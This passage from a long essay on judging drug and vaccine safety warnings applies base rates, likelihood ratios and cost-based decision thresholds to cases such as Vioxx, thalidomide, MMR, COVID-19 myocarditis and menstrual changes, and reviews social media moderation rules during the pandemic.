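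Adding Vioxx to Loke's earlier study barely changes the result. The study found support for 3 of 63 suspicions (5%), and Vioxx would make it 4 of 64 (6%). Even that increase overstates the rate, because the person making the argument chose Vioxx for having turned out badly. Also adding Bendectin, a suspicion that was not supported, would make it 4 of 65.

People can also cite Vioxx in support of any claim, true or false. If 50 of 1,000 claims that contradict regulators were true, and people cited Vioxx for half of the true claims and half of the false ones, they would cite it for 25 true claims and 475 false ones. Of the claims for which they cited it, 5% would be true, the same share as in the full 1,000. Citing Vioxx would be evidence for a claim only if people with true claims were more likely to do it, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

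Comparing a new case to Vioxx is more reasonable when the two are alike in some relevant way, for example because the maker has kept trial results from the public. Half of new boxed warnings come within seven years of a drug's launch, according to the older estimate in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The comparison is therefore also more reasonable for a drug launched two years ago than for one that millions of people have taken for 30 years, unless the alleged harm is very rare or slow to appear.

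## Which features of a warning should change belief

A base rate gives every warning in a group the same probability, although some of those warnings come with much better evidence than others. Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move the starting probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 75%, for example, is the same as odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is:

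odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive the evidence sounds.

### Bayes' rule on Venning's reports

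Venning accepted 35 of 47 anecdotal reports as correct and could not verify the other 12, so the starting odds for any one of them are 35 to 12, or 74%. Suppose a reader then learns that a particular report lacked good support when a journal published it. Of the 35 correct reports, 7 (20%) lacked good support. All 12 of the unverified reports (100%) did. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 1.00 = 0.2, and

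35/12 × 0.2 = 7/12

Odds of 7 to 12 are a probability of 7/19, or 37%.

The arithmetic is sound, but the example is weak evidence about reports in general. With only 12 unverified reports, a few different outcomes would change the answer. The example also counts every unverified report as false. If 6 of the 12 were true, the odds for a poorly supported report would be 13 to 6, or 68%. The biggest problem is that Venning judged 28 reports correct because they had good support, so no well supported report could end up among the 12 failures. His data therefore cannot show that good support predicts truth.

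### What moved European regulators

Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, reduce this problem, because regulators and not the researchers decided each outcome. They studied 172 signals that the EMA's safety committee had assessed between 2012 and 2016. The committee changed the product information after 101 of them and closed the other 71 without action. Their counts give these likelihood ratios:

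| Feature of the signal | Label changed (101) | No action (71) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from three or more types of source | 18 (18%) | 2 (3%) | 6.3 |
| Drug on the market for five years or less | 16 (16%) | 5 (7%) | 2.2 |
| Established or hypothesised mechanism | 74 (73%) | 28 (39%) | 1.9 |
| Same harm on the labels of related drugs | 14 (14%) | 7 (10%) | 1.4 |
| At least one report of positive rechallenge | 34 (34%) | 18 (25%) | 1.3 |
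| Disproportionate number of reports | 40 (40%) | 31 (44%) | 0.9 |

A label change does not prove harm, and the committee probably considered mechanisms and sources in its decisions, so the comparison is partly circular. The highest ratio also depends on only two closed signals. Still, most of these features shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

Suppose a new signal starts with a probability of 10%, the success rate in the vaccine surveillance project. That is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence from three types of source would raise the odds to 6.3 to 9, or 41%. A plausible mechanism would multiply them by another 1.9, for a probability of 57%. The second step probably overstates the probability, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the features are independent, and a single laboratory study could supply both the mechanism and the third type of source.

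### Features that deserve weight

Rechallenge, in which a patient takes the suspected drug again, ranks low in the table, but most specialists rank it high. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) calls a positive result one of the strongest types of evidence, provided that doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. An illness with some other cause is unlikely to return just when the patient restarts the drug. If a rash had a 2% chance of returning that week by coincidence and a 60% chance if the drug caused it, the likelihood ratio would be 30, enough to raise the probability that the drug was the cause from 10% to 77%.

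Insani and colleagues probably found a much lower ratio because they required only one positive rechallenge among all the reports about a drug, and a widely used drug can produce one by chance. Selective reporting is another problem. *Correlation versus Causation?*, a study of liver reactions to the painkiller flupirtine, had rechallenge results for 14 of 226 cases, and the problem returned or worsened in 13 of them, but patients who restarted the drug without trouble had less reason to tell anyone. Many of the rechallenges happened when patients restarted the drug without supervision, which is dangerous. A model can ask whether a reaction has come back, but it should never suggest taking the drug again to find out.

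Recovery after stopping a drug is weaker evidence, because many illnesses pass or come and go without treatment.

A known pharmacological route makes a harm less surprising. Venning accepted a report of liver damage from the antidepressant phenoxypropazine, based on only two patients, because doctors had already linked five chemically related drugs to the same problem. But a plausible route can mislead. A 1963 report of a particular type of anaemia in one patient on the antibiotic nitrofurantoin looked reasonable because the drug is related to a substance that causes that anaemia, yet nobody published another case in the next 18 years.

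People can propose a mechanism for almost any harm, as Wakefield did for MMR, so a good reason to think a harm impossible is sometimes more informative than a proposed mechanism. The EMA's committee rejected a signal linking the antibody drugs adalimumab and infliximab to brain tumours partly because their molecules are probably too large to enter the brain. The lack of a known mechanism is a much weaker objection, since a drug can act in ways nobody has discovered.

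Timing is most useful as evidence when it is specific. Venning had no doubt about five reports of immediate reactions, including a severe allergic reaction to the antifungal drug griseofulvin. Hammad and colleagues point out that a drug that leaves the body quickly is not a plausible cause of an illness that begins several weeks after the last dose. Timing means little when an illness usually begins at the age when people receive the treatment, as with autism and the MMR vaccine.

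A suspected harm is also more likely to be real if it becomes more common or more severe at higher doses. Venning suggested looking for case series in which most cases occurred near the top of the normal dose range. Rofecoxib's risk, for example, was higher above 25 mg a day. But doctors often give sicker patients larger doses, so researchers need to check that patients on different doses were otherwise similar. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* prompted language models to look for a dose-response pattern in individual reports.

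Several cases of a very rare illness can be convincing without a comparison group. Venning accepted five cases linking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic, to Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, because both the exposure and the illness were unusual. If 1,000 people had taken the degraded drug and 1 in 100,000 would have developed the syndrome anyway, chance would produce 0.01 cases on average, and the probability of five or more would be less than one in a trillion. A single case is far less persuasive, because among a million users of a drug, a few will develop a rare illness by chance.

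For common illnesses, a count of cases is almost useless without the number expected in the absence of the drug. McBride provided this comparison in his letter about thalidomide, which gave an abnormality rate of almost 20% against the usual 1.5%. Controlled studies also supply an expected rate. Replication helps most when the second study has different weaknesses from the first, because two studies that both rely on mothers' memories can easily be wrong in the same way.

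### When one anecdote is enough

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of case in which doctors can establish that a product harmed a particular patient, without a rechallenge or a controlled study:

- The injury contains the drug, as when a kidney stone consists of the HIV drug indinavir.
- The location or pattern of the injury identifies the cause, as when a cancer drug leaks from a vein and damages the tissue around it.
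- A test reproduces the damage, as when a patch of skin reacts to light only where doctors have applied the drug.
- The patient has an infection with the same organism that was in the product, such as the live virus in a mumps vaccine.

The likelihood ratio in these cases is very large, because the injury could hardly have happened without the product. A stone that contains only a little of the drug doesn't qualify, since the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. Aronson and Hauben add that researchers still need larger studies to find out how often the harm occurs.

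Most public disputes about medicines concern harms such as heart attacks, cancer or autism, which usually leave no such trace.

### Features that carry little weight alone

Credentials help a person understand the evidence, but false warnings often have well-qualified supporters. Duesberg was an authority on retroviruses, while the first specific warning about thalidomide came from a general practitioner. *The Social Bifurcation of Reality* cites a study of 480 anti-vaccination websites that found appeals to expert opinion on almost 60% of them. Long lists of signatures are no better as evidence. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* points out that the world has at least 10 million scientists, counting engineers and surgeons, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. But 500 dissenters who all specialised in the disputed question could be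 important.

We can learn equally little from whether a critic is an outsider. Outside cardiologists were right to worry about rofecoxib, and so was Graham, who worked for the FDA. The magistrate who influenced Mbeki was also an outsider, but he was wrong.

Conflicts of interest occur on both sides. Merck had billions of dollars at stake in Vioxx, Wakefield had received money from a lawyer's office, and the researchers who pooled Merck's placebo trials had worked for people suing the company. According to Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt*, Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry. Dismissing everyone with a financial interest would remove good evidence along with bad.

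Funding can still show where to look for errors. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) discusses studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies found a link with harm, and no industry-funded study did. That contrast was a strong reason for suspicion, but the flaw was in the methods. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Anyone could check for this flaw without knowing what the researchers wanted to find.

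Confidence costs nothing to express, and some of the best warnings, such as the cardiologists' 2001 critique of rofecoxib, were cautious.

Persecution is also a poor guide to whether a dissenter is right. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* quotes passages from the book *The Real Anthony Fauci* that portray Duesberg as the victim of a powerful orthodoxy, although he was wrong about HIV. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher who supported smoking bans, accused anti-smoking groups of exaggerating some dangers of secondhand smoke. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he says that fellow campaigners then accused him of taking tobacco money and that he was expelled from an email discussion list. If his account is accurate, they treated him unfairly, but a reader would still have to examine the data on secondhand smoke to know whether he was right.

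### Marks of misinformation

A common sign of a weak warning is a missing denominator, as in a post that says "400 people died after this vaccine" but not how many people received it. The number may be accurate, but it can't support the claim that the vaccine is dangerous.

A warning also becomes less credible when its claim changes each time someone tests it. Some defenders of the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism fell back to saying that it did so only in a small group of susceptible children. That suggestion was fair, and researchers tested it, but it was a narrower claim that needed its own evidence. Someone who retreats again after each negative result will eventually claim a harm too rare for any study to detect, which the original evidence no longer supports.

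The third mark is explaining away contrary data. If a person treats a study that finds harm as proof, and a study that finds none as proof of a cover-up, no result could lower their confidence. In Bayesian terms, they have given contrary evidence a likelihood ratio of at least 1 before seeing it. *Manifestation of Health Denialism in Attitudes toward COVID-19 Vaccination* lists related tactics, including selective citation and impossible expectations. Demanding proof that a vaccine has never harmed anyone is an impossible expectation, because no study can rule out every tiny risk.

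Defenders of a product can explain away unfavorable evidence too, as Merck did with its naproxen theory. A post with all these features may still repeat a true warning that began elsewhere. A model should therefore look for the original evidence before dismissing the claim.

### Can general criteria identify harmful dissent?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether anyone can turn such marks into a general test. Biddle and Leuschner think it is possible in some cases. They propose that dissent from an accepted hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge when it meets four conditions together:

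1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established research standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two sets of risks fall largely on different people.

Producer risk here means the danger that a company suffers because people wrongly conclude its product is harmful. Public risk means the danger that people suffer because they wrongly conclude a product is safe. Tobacco companies' denial that smoking causes lung cancer meets all four conditions.

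The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to judge scientists' motives. Scientists may sincerely believe a convenient conclusion, and money or ambition can motivate good research. But choosing insensitive rats violates a standard that toxicologists had stated openly, whatever the motive. Ignoring such dissent also does harm, because scientists must keep answering objections they have already refuted. Biddle and Leuschner report that the climate scientist Michael Mann had to seek legal advice after a US congressman demanded his computer code, data and funding records. Nash argues in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* that acting against problematic dissent is therefore sometimes the best choice.

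In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the criteria proposed so far are flawed. Their most damaging objection, which Miller sets out in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), is that Biddle and Leuschner's third condition misses two of the clearest medical cases. It misses the denial that HIV causes AIDS and the claim that childhood vaccines are dangerous because both go against the financial interests of drug companies. Biddle and Leuschner could reply that they never claimed to catch every case, but a test that misses these two is of little help in medicine.

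Biddle and Leuschner designed their conditions for people who deny a harm, such as tobacco companies. Someone who warns that a product is dangerous is usually more willing to risk harming the producer than the public, so the third condition will almost never apply to a safety critique, whether it is as sound as Lenz's or as poor as Wakefield's.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object to the second condition, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. Data that one group discards as noise may look like a signal to another. And identifying bad dissent does not settle what to do about it. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they call targeting dissent "misguided and dangerous" and would rather address the reasons people distrust scientists.

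Miller tries to repair the test by replacing the conditions about producers with broader ones about legitimate procedures and a fair distribution of risk. He also rejects research whose design makes an unwelcome result almost impossible. In his example, nearly all the ladybirds that ate genetically modified corn in one experiment had died after eight days. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

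That rule about evidence is useful, but fairness is harder to apply. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS say that antiretroviral drugs put patients at unfair risk, and everyone else says that withholding the drugs does. Miller would settle this by asking which view better explains a wide range of evidence and has the support of a diverse group of researchers. So a reader has to judge whether HIV causes AIDS before deciding whose dissent is unfair. In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott concludes that such criteria work well in egregious cases but leave room for disagreement in difficult ones, such as the treatment of long-term symptoms after Lyme disease.

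For a model answering a health question, de Melo-Martín and Intemann have the stronger case. Who profits from a product does not determine whether it causes blindness. Of Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions, only the one about research standards bears directly on whether it does, and a model can check each study's standards without first deciding whether the critic belongs to a harmful group.

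### Thalidomide and MMR when the warnings were new

Although Lenz's warning in November 1961 and Wakefield's in February 1998 have different reputations, both relied on parents' memories and neither came with a controlled study.

| Feature | Lenz on thalidomide | Wakefield on MMR |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the harm | Extremely rare, with a sudden run of cases | Common enough for coincidence to explain the cases |
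| Timing | Mothers took the drug early in pregnancy | Signs usually appear at about the age of vaccination |
| Mechanism | None established | Proposed, but symptoms came in the wrong order |
| Comparison rate | Known to be very low | None given for vaccinated children |
| Source of the link | Mothers' answers, some to a leading question | Parents' memories, at a clinic interested in bowel disease |

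Suppose an outsider gave both claims a starting probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The run of phocomelia cases must have had some new cause, and the main doubt was whether it was thalidomide. If Lenz's findings were 20 times as likely if thalidomide was the cause as if something else was, the odds would rise to 20 to 9, or 69%. McBride's letter from Australia a month later, with a ratio of 10, would raise the probability to 96%. These ratios are rough judgements, but a more sceptical reader who used 5 both times would still reach 74%.

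Eight children whose parents linked their symptoms to MMR were about as likely to turn up at that clinic whether or not the vaccine caused autism, so their cases have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The order of the symptoms counted against Wakefield's theory. If that evidence has a ratio of 0.5, the odds fall to 1 to 18, or a probability of about 5%. That was enough to justify a proper study, but not nearly enough to justify telling parents that the vaccine caused autism.

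The same method would have given a modest score to a 1963 report linking the contraceptive pill to heart attacks, a warning that proved true. The report had no controlled comparison, and heart attacks also happen without the pill. Another 1963 report found that the pill changed clotting factors, which made the link more plausible but didn't confirm it. A reader at the time could reasonably have given the claim a probability of 10% or 20%. Venning thought researchers should promptly start checking such claims when the suspected harm is both common and serious.

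## What each kind of error costs and where to set the threshold

A reader in 1963 who thought the report linking the contraceptive pill to heart attacks had a 15% chance of being right still had to decide whether to warn women. Warning every woman on the pill would have frightened many of them over a claim that was probably false, and some would have stopped taking it and had unwanted pregnancies. Saying nothing would have left some women exposed to a danger they could have avoided. Whether 15% was enough to justify a warning depends on how much worse one of these outcomes is than the other.

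### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true. Let *F* be the cost of passing on a false alarm, and let *M* be the cost of a missed warning, meaning the harm that passing it on would have prevented. Someone who passes the warning on pays *F* only if it is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Someone who withholds it pays *M* only if it is true, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Passing it on is the better choice when

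(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed warning is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed warning, it is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The 1963 reader's 15% would have been above the first threshold but far below the second. The threshold depends only on how much worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to decide how bad a heart attack is in absolute terms.

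Doctors have used this reasoning since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied it to patients with an uncertain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses malaria as an example of a low threshold and chemotherapy as an example of a high one. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting it.

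Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the losses. People who assess drug warnings can make a related mistake by leaving out how often the harm occurs. Because *p* covers only whether the drug causes the harm at all, *M* has to reflect both how bad the harm is and how often it happens. NAION can destroy the sight in one eye, but GLP-1 drugs may cause only about one extra case for every 38,000 people treated for a year. A model that set *M* as if every user would lose sight in one eye would put the threshold close to zero and tell people with diabetes to stop taking their medicine.

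How harmful each kind of error is also depends on the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues weight the harm of a treatment by how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. A pilot might fear losing sight in one eye more than a somewhat higher risk of a heart attack, while another person might feel the opposite. A model rarely has information about these preferences, which is a good reason to describe the trade-off before recommending anything.

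### What changes the ratio

A false alarm about a drug does less harm when patients have a safe substitute. Most people on rofecoxib could have taken another painkiller. At the VIGOR trial's rates, switching 1,000 of them to naproxen for a year meant about 6 fewer heart attacks and 8 more serious stomach or bowel events. If a heart attack is three times as bad as one of those events, the switch prevented more harm than it caused.

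If the difference in heart attacks was due to chance, switching would have caused 8 units of harm, so *F* is 8. If it was real, staying on rofecoxib would have caused 18 units of harm from heart attacks but prevented 8 from bleeding, so *M* is 10. The threshold for switching is 8/18, or 44%. For patients at low risk of bleeding, who might have had only 2 extra events, *F* is 2, *M* is 16 and the threshold falls to 11%. The weight of three and the 2 events are assumptions, but the difference between the two drugs was very unlikely to be due to chance, so many patients had good reason to switch in 2000.

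A parent who refuses a measles vaccine during an outbreak has no comparable substitute, because the child's main alternative route to lasting immunity is to catch measles. An unvaccinated child can also infect babies who are too young for the vaccine, so a false alarm can harm people who never heard the warning. The fall in vaccination after the MMR claim had this effect in Swansea years later.

The threshold should also depend on whether each error can be reversed. A pregnant woman who gave up thalidomide because of a false alarm would have lost some sleep and could have started taking it again the next week. If the warning was true and she kept taking the drug, nobody could undo the damage to her baby. If missing a true warning was 999 times as bad as heeding a false one, it was worth acting on a warning with more than a 0.1% chance of being true, and Lenz's evidence had passed that threshold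 before he finished his talk in Düsseldorf. But stopping a drug is not always so easy to reverse. Someone who stops taking a medicine that prevents strokes may have a stroke before they change their mind.

### One claim, several thresholds

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that doctors also need thresholds for decisions other than treatment, such as referring a patient or telling someone they have an untreatable disease. Similarly, a model needs a threshold for each way it might respond to a claim. The table calculates these thresholds for the claim that Ozempic can cause blindness, using invented costs.

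| Response | Cost if the claim is false (*F*) | Cost of withholding it if the claim is true (*M*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the claim as an open question and give the size of the risk | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Suggest discussing it with a doctor | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Advise stopping the drug | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A model that gave the claim a 40% probability in August 2024 would have described the evidence and suggested talking to a doctor, but would not have told the user to stop taking the drug. Applying the 5% threshold to everything would have led it to talk people out of a useful drug, while with the 90% threshold it would probably still have said nothing when the FDA required a warning in November 2026.

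The first threshold is lower still when the user has raised the claim, because they already know about it. Volunteering the same claim to someone who only asked how to store the injection pens does more harm, since that person may never have worried about it.

The harm from an error also depends on how the model describes a claim. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* covers a study by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, who tested how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories affected people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that Facebook users in the United States saw in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions by a predicted 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines lowered intentions by a predicted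 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, because far more people saw them.

One of these was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. More than 50 million people saw it on Facebook, over six times the views of all the flagged links combined. The headline was accurate but didn't say how many people had been vaccinated. The study predicted intentions rather than counting vaccinations, so the true effect could be much smaller. Even so, the finding is a good reason to include the size of the risk in the first row of the table. A model that repeated only the headline would do more harm if the suspicion was false, so it would need a higher threshold.

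### Platform rules in the COVID-19 years

During the pandemic, social media companies had to decide which medical claims to allow among billions of posts. They mostly adopted the conclusions of health authorities instead of making their own judgments.

On 28 January 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced a rule for public health emergencies. It would remove a claim if health authorities said that the claim was false and could directly contribute to imminent physical harm. Meta (2022) later explained the rule to the Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review its moderation. Meta relied on bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the CDC, and did not judge for itself what was true. By 2022 it had a list of 80 forbidden claims, which included absurd ones, such as that COVID-19 vaccines make people magnetic, and broad ones, such as that the vaccines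 "kill or seriously harm people".

YouTube's October 2020 rule went further. According to a letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the rule allowed the company to remove content about vaccines that "contradicts consensus from health authorities". Twitter announced in December 2020 that it would remove vaccine misinformation, and from March 2021 it banned accounts that repeatedly broke its rule.

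Such a rule covers true and false dissent alike. If YouTube had existed in 1961 and applied a similar rule to medicines, its moderators could have removed Lenz's warning about thalidomide as easily as Wakefield's 1998 warning about MMR. An AI developer that gave its model the same rule would have the same problem.

The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) describes how Meta asked a health authority whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, and whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence that they do, but mentioned cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in vaccinated teenage boys and young men. It added that unfounded fear of heart attacks "or other heart conditions" could put people off the vaccine. The reply was careful, but a moderator would have struggled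 to apply it, because a teenager with chest pain after an injection might well write that the vaccine had given him a heart attack.

Meta did make exceptions for questions and for posts about a named person's experience, as long as those posts made no sweeping claim and did not urge others to act. Under the written rules, a woman could report that her own period came late after her injection.

Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content as COVID-19 misinformation and restored 1.3 million of them, about 5%, after appeals. Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the staff, so this figure is not an error rate. Meta also changed its mind about at least two claims it had been removing, one about the origin of the virus and the other about its death rate. It had not asked the health authorities again whether the claims still on its list were false.

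Moderators had serious reasons for these rules. In January 2020 the virus appeared to kill about 2% of the people known to have it, nobody had a treatment, and reliable information was scarce. Meta had also seen false claims contribute to harm. In Pakistan in 2019, rumours about the polio vaccine preceded deadly attacks on the health workers giving it.

Gentler methods worked poorly. Fact-checkers never looked at the vast majority of the posts in their queue. When they labeled a post, on average only 3% of Facebook users clicked to find out why. Meta also put neutral labels on posts about COVID-19, with links to reliable information. In its own research, Meta found that these labels had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared misinformation, and early results suggested they might not change people's knowledge or attitudes either.

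People the Oversight Board consulted in several regions argued that, while many were still dying, it was better to err on the side of saving lives. In the formula's terms, they thought *F* was much larger than *M*. That is right for the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19, which is almost certainly false and could kill someone. It is much less clearly right for a report of a new side effect, because a missed warning can leave patients unable to recognise an illness and doctors unaware that they should look for it.

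The companies later withdrew the rules. Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on 23 November 2022. Meta dropped its own in the United States and other countries that had ended their COVID-19 emergencies (Engadget, *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*). YouTube had retired its separate COVID-19 rules by December 2024 (Deseret News, 2025), and its parent company said in September 2025 that people banned under the old rules could return. CBS News reported that YouTube still covers COVID-19 claims under its general policy on medical misinformation, and that Republicans in Congress had pressed technology companies to reverse their decisions. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about whether the forbidden claims were true.

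### Late periods after vaccination

Soon after Covid vaccination began, women began reporting late, heavy or missed periods. By September 2021 Britain's medicines regulator had received more than 30,000 reports of menstrual changes or unexpected bleeding. It said the reports did not support a link, because they were few compared with the number of women vaccinated and menstrual problems are common anyway. But the reports could not rule out a link, and the vaccine trials had not systematically recorded menstrual cycles.

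Data from period-tracking apps settled part of the question, because women had recorded their cycles before and after vaccination instead of recalling them later. Alison Edelman and colleagues published the first such study in January 2022, with records from 3,959 Americans. The change in cycle length differed by less than a day between vaccinated and unvaccinated women. Their larger international study later that year covered 19,622 people. According to *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination*, cycles were 0.71 days longer with the first dose (99.3% interval 0.47 to 0.96) and 0.56 days longer with the second (0.28 to 0.84).

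A separate team found similar effects in *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study*. The mRNA vaccines lengthened cycles by 0.50 days after the first dose and 0.39 after the second. The single-dose Johnson & Johnson vaccine added 1.26 days. Cycles then returned to their usual length.

Few women would notice an average increase of 0.71 days, or about 17 hours, so it does not fully explain why so many complained. Some had much larger changes, and many others probably had an ordinary late period that happened to follow an injection. The app studies also left out people using hormonal contraception and measured cycle length better than heavy bleeding. In October 2022, the EMA's safety committee recommended adding heavy menstrual bleeding to the product information for both mRNA vaccines as a possible side effect.

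COVID-19 itself had a similar effect. In *Associations Among Menstrual Cycle Length, Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19), and Vaccination*, unvaccinated people who caught the disease had cycles 1.45 days longer than usual. That was not significantly different from the change after vaccination, but a larger share of the infected group had a change of more than eight days. In *Older adolescents and young adults may be at higher risk*, Payne, Edelman and colleagues (2025) described the small, temporary increase in cycle length in adult women as a consistent finding and studied which ages it affected most.

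In mid-2021 a model could have told a woman whose period was late after a COVID-19 vaccination that many others had reported the same thing, that nobody had yet studied it properly, and that a pregnancy test might be sensible. If the vaccine had turned out not to affect periods, that answer would have done little harm. It would have done much more if the model had also speculated about infertility, because that could have led women to refuse the vaccine. Telling her that the vaccine could not affect her period would have been wrong.

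### Myocarditis in young men

Officials recognised myocarditis more quickly. Doctors in Israel described six cases after the Pfizer vaccine, five of them after the second dose. All six patients were men, and their median age was 23. *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?* recounts that American doctors and patients had sent VAERS 1,226 reports of myocarditis by 11 June 2021, after about 296 million doses.

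That is about 4 reports per million doses overall, but the rate was much higher in boys aged 16 and 17. *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24* gives their rate after a second Pfizer dose as 10.6 per 100,000 doses, or about 1 in 9,400, which is about 25 times the overall rate. Among patients under 30, about 96% went to hospital, and 87% no longer had symptoms when they left.

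Early findings conflicted. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination*, a review from July 2021, cites an American analysis of people aged 16 to 24 that found no excess of myocarditis or of pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart (risk ratio 0.94, interval 0.59 to 1.52). It also gives an Israeli government estimate that 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 6,000 men aged 16 to 24 developed one of the two conditions, 5 to 25 times the usual rate. The American interval was too wide to exclude a 50% increase, and combining men with women could have diluted a risk that fell mostly on men. The FDA added a warning about half a year after Americans began receiving the vaccines, before the review appeared.

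This case also shows that a true warning does not always justify the most drastic advice. The CDC's advisers reviewed the evidence on 23 June 2021 and continued to recommend vaccination from the age of 12. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* reports the estimates for males aged 12 to 29:

| Among males aged 12 to 29 | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Myocarditis cases per million second doses | 40.6 |
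| COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented per million vaccinated | 560 |
| COVID-19 intensive care admissions prevented per million vaccinated | 138 |
| COVID-19 deaths prevented per million vaccinated | 6 |

On these figures, vaccination prevented about 14 hospital admissions for each case of myocarditis. A young man who refused the vaccine would have been worse off on average even if he was certain that it could cause myocarditis. *M* is therefore negative for the advice to refuse, and no probability can justify giving it. The advice to seek help for chest pain in the days after an injection had a threshold close to zero.

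The comparison is less one-sided for some people. If the risk was 1 in 3,000, the top of the Israeli range, the ratio falls from 14 to less than 2. It would fall further for a man who had already recovered from COVID-19, or at a time when few people were catching it. A model that repeated the June 2021 conclusion to every young man in later years could have been wrong, even though the advisers' decision was reasonable at the time.

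Meta's figure of 27 million removals covers all the claims it banned, so it does not show how many posts about myocarditis or menstrual changes the company took down. Platform rules also did not prevent doctors from publishing cases or regulators from investigating them. The narrower, documented problem is that officials sometimes treated a lack of evidence as reassurance, and the platforms' rules gave moderators little room to leave up claims that were still uncertain.

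### Whether removing posts worked

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, tested whether Facebook's removals worked. They chose 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines, and compared activity after November 2020 with the level earlier trends predicted.

By the end of February 2022, Facebook had removed 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages, but also 12 of the 102 provaccine pages. Antivaccine pages had about half as many posts as predicted, and antivaccine groups had about a third as many. Yet likes, comments and shares in those groups totaled 33% more than predicted (interval 5% to 69%). On the antivaccine pages, allegations of severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines made up a larger share of posts than before.

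Public vaccination began a few weeks after the study's starting point, so interest in vaccines would have risen anyway, and engagement might have grown even more without the removals. To allow for this, Broniatowski and colleagues compared the antivaccine groups with provaccine ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but they had only eight provaccine groups. The study therefore provides no good evidence that removal reduced engagement, and only weak evidence that it backfired.

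Results from Twitter were similar. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. The best-known American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets after the rules came in, but other sceptical communities grew, and sceptics' overall share of tweets about vaccines rose from about 25% to about 60%. Their tweets were also retweeted more, from about once for every 500 followers to once for every 200.

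Those numbers don't prove that the bans made things worse. Many supporters of vaccination may have stopped tweeting about it after their injections, which would raise the sceptics' share whatever Twitter did. Broniatowski and colleagues think it implausible that other events hid the effects of a successful policy, but they describe their results as associations. They also found that sceptics talked more about civil liberties and politics, and tentatively suggest that this was because people resent attempts to restrict them.

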